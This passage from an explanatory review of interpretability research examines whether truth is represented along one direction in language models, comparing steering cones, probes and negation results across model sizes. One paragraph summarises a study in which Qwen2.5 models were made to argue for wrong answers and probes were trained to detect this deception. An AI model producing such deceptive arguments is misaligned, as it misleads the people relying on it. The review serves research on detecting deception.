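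But the ups and downs must be partly due to the search, because every large cone contains smaller ones. If a four-dimensional cone has the edges v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, then (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₃ + v₄)/√2 are perpendicular, and every direction between them belongs to the cone. Since directions in the four-dimensional cone switch 78.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on average, the model probably also has a two-dimensional cone that does much better than 45.1 per cent, which the search didn't find. The same argument applies to Qwen2.5-14B, which scores 91.2 per cent with four dimensions but 100 with five.

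So the low rates for small models partly reflect how well the search worked. We can't tell how much the rates would change if the search started from different random vectors, because the table has only one average for each model and number of dimensions.

### How both findings can be true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the same direction separates true from false statements of different kinds, whereas Yu and colleagues counted perpendicular vectors that switch the model's answers to one kind of question. A model could use the same direction for every topic and still have five perpendicular vectors that each point partly along it, as in the counterexample with a single readout.

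A shared direction could even make larger cones easier to find. Suppose a model scores statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals along three perpendicular readout directions, w₁, w₂ and w₃. A vector v that works equally well for all three topics has the same cosine c with each readout. Its cosine with their average direction, (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/√3, is then √3·c. For five perpendicular vectors, the squares of these cosines can add up to at most one, so

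5 × 3c² ≤ 1, which gives c ≤ 0.26.

If all three topics share one readout, the limit is 0.45. With separate readouts, each vector would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to have the same effect, so a model that had become more unified could support more steering vectors at a given strength. This is only a possible link, because the cones come from late layers, where even a small model may already have combined its judgements into one answer.

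A single direction steers the model at every size tested. In the cone experiments, one-dimensional cones switched at least 98.6 per cent of answers, and the difference in means worked at 13 and 70 billion parameters. The claim that no other direction can change the answer becomes weaker as models get larger, and it already looks doubtful for Gemma-2-2B, where a two-dimensional cone switched every answer.

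### More room, or an easier search

The larger cones may exist only because wider models make extra vectors easier to find. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the same trend for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5 models, and suggests that the wider residual stream explains it (5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one). Since the trend also appears for refusal, it may have little to do with truth.

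All of these models have more than enough dimensions for five perpendicular vectors, so if width matters, it must be for another reason. A wider model gives the search more numbers to adjust, with 10,240 for a five-dimensional cone in Qwen2.5-3B and 25,600 in Qwen2.5-14B. Width might also reduce side effects. A vector only partly aligned with the readout has most of its length in other directions, which might be more likely to disturb something else in a narrow model. The search would then reject the vector for changing the model's output on unrelated instructions.

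The published results don't settle whether width is the cause. Gemma-2-2B is wider than Qwen2.5-3B, but its five-dimensional cone works much worse. Output on unrelated instructions changed less in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B, as we would expect if width helped, but it changed more in Qwen2.5-14B than in Qwen2.5-7B. If the control with randomly divided statements also gave larger cones in wider models, the trend would reflect the power of the search.

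The number of directions a probe can use also seems to grow with model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models argue for either the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Removing a probe's direction can leave behind some of the information it used, so these counts don't measure how many dimensions truth has.

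Boxo and colleagues also think that the width of the residual stream is important. Training matters as well as size. A 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in reasoning also had nearly 100 directions, and probes on it were about 90 per cent accurate, compared with about 80 per cent for the ordinary model of that size. Larger models were also better at producing deceptive responses. Another model classified 79.2 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, but only 66.5 per cent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Some of the weaker probe results may therefore come from poor examples of deception.

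Adarsh and colleagues suggest that width plays a similar role in how models respond to context. They measured how far relevant passages and irrelevant text each turned the vector between supporting and refuting a claim. For political claims, relevant passages turned it 12 to 14 degrees further than irrelevant text did in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 18 to 21 degrees further in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. In models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the difference was between about −5 and +1 degrees, but relevant passages still lengthened the vector more.

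The researchers propose that wide models have room to represent different contexts as different directions, while narrow models have to rely on vector length. But the larger models often showed the difference in length too. The four models also came from different families, so their training may explain the contrast. The measurements don't depend on which claims are true, so they are at most indirect evidence about truth directions.

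### Size or knowledge

Larger models usually have more factual knowledge, so a trend with size could be due to that knowledge. The cone experiments largely avoid this problem, because all five models answered nearly every test statement correctly. Gaps in factual knowledge therefore don't explain why the small models had weaker cones.

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, proposed in July 2026 that truth takes up fewer dimensions when a model knows the facts. His evidence is the gap between his single direction and a full logistic regression probe. The table gives this gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

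| Statements | Single direction, AUROC | Full probe, AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| common facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

To estimate how much the model knew, he gave it 200 prompts from CounterFact and checked whether the right answer appeared in the next eight tokens. It did for 64 of them (32 per cent). Yet the gap on CounterFact is only 0.011 wider than on facts the model knows, which is less than the sampling error of a single AUROC. He puts that error at about 0.022 for 250 pairs of statements, and there were only 45 pairs of common facts.

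The large increase comes from mixing two datasets. Vicidomini attributes it to the variety of the material, since one direction has to work for several kinds of statement that have different truth directions. These three gaps therefore reflect the variety of the statements more than the model's knowledge.

He also compared models within the same family. The table shows the families for which he tested more than one model, all on CounterFact.

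| Model | Facts known, of 200 | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
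| Granite 1B | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

Vicidomini concludes that within each family, the gap shrinks as the number of known facts rises. This holds for the two Llama models and the three Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. But the gap widens slightly from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B and from the smaller Granite model to the larger one, although the number of known facts rises in both cases. In Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning nearly eliminates the gap while the number of known facts falls by two. Most of the other differences are no larger than the sampling error. Across all 14 models he tested, the correlation between the share of known facts and the gap is only about −0.07, though he warns that the shares aren't comparable between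 families.

There is better evidence for a link between how much a model knows and how well truth can be read from its activations. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model trained mainly for programming, has twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B but knows roughly as many of the facts. Its AUROCs are 0.790 and 0.848, almost the same as the smaller model's 0.792 and 0.854. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model knows more and scores higher on both measures. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that extra size doesn't help much unless the model also learns more of the relevant facts.

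In the study by Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth probe's AUROC in Pythia-6.9B rose during training as the model learned more facts, although its size stayed the same. A one-layer model in the same study also developed a truth direction once it had memorized its facts, so a truth direction doesn't require a large model.

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that accuracy in detecting truthfulness rises with model size, from 70.3 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 to 78.4 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter version, and from 66.0 per cent in Llama-2-7B to 70.2 per cent in Llama-2-13B. The method uses many vectors from the models' MLP layers, so we can't infer from the improvement whether truth lies along one direction.

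### Negation and more capable models

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements about a topic also worked on negated ones. They used six topics and counted a probe as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics on which probes worked |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
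| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that a consistent truth direction appears only in more capable models. Capability fits these results better than size does. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same number of parameters, but probes worked on none of the topics in the older model and on four in the newer one. Probes also worked on four topics in Mistral-7B, which is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements in a first-generation LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, although those probes were non-linear and trained on different data.

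In the plane that Bürger and colleagues describe, if the general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P are perpendicular, an AUROC above 0.5 means that t_G is longer than t_P. The table therefore counts the topics on which t_G was longer at the layer that Bao and colleagues chose. Even the model that succeeded on all six topics may still have had a t_P, because success only required an AUROC above 0.5.

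The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, t_G and t_P are about equally strong at layer 12, and that t_G becomes stronger after that. A probe at a later layer might have worked on more topics. The apparent difference between small and large models could partly be that small models reach the same stage of processing at a later layer. Comparing the models at every layer would show whether the small ones reach that stage later or not at all.

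### What a cleaner comparison would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of size. Marks and Tegmark compared three sizes from one family, and Yu and colleagues used three Qwen models and two Gemma models. Bao and colleagues combined two generations of Llama, which also differed in training, and ran the 70-billion-parameter models at reduced numerical precision to fit them in memory.

With so few models, a trend can easily be a coincidence. Vicidomini first found, in four models, that how attention and MLP steps strengthen or weaken the truth signal seemed to depend on model size. When he extended the comparison to ten models, the pattern no longer followed parameter count.

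There also seems to be no open study that compares truth directions in models much larger than 70 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. The trend towards a shared direction could continue in larger models, or stop once a model handles simple statements reliably. The number of steering directions is even harder to extrapolate, because the search stopped at five dimensions and the three larger models were already close to the maximum rate.

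Training checkpoints could help separate the effects of size and knowledge. Researchers could choose a late checkpoint of a small model and an early checkpoint of a large one that classify the same statements correctly, then compare how similar each model's truth directions are across topics and how many perpendicular vectors switch its answers. If the results were similar, knowledge would be the better explanation. If the larger model still had more such vectors, its width or the ease of the search would be more likely causes, and the control with randomly divided statements could test the ease of the search.
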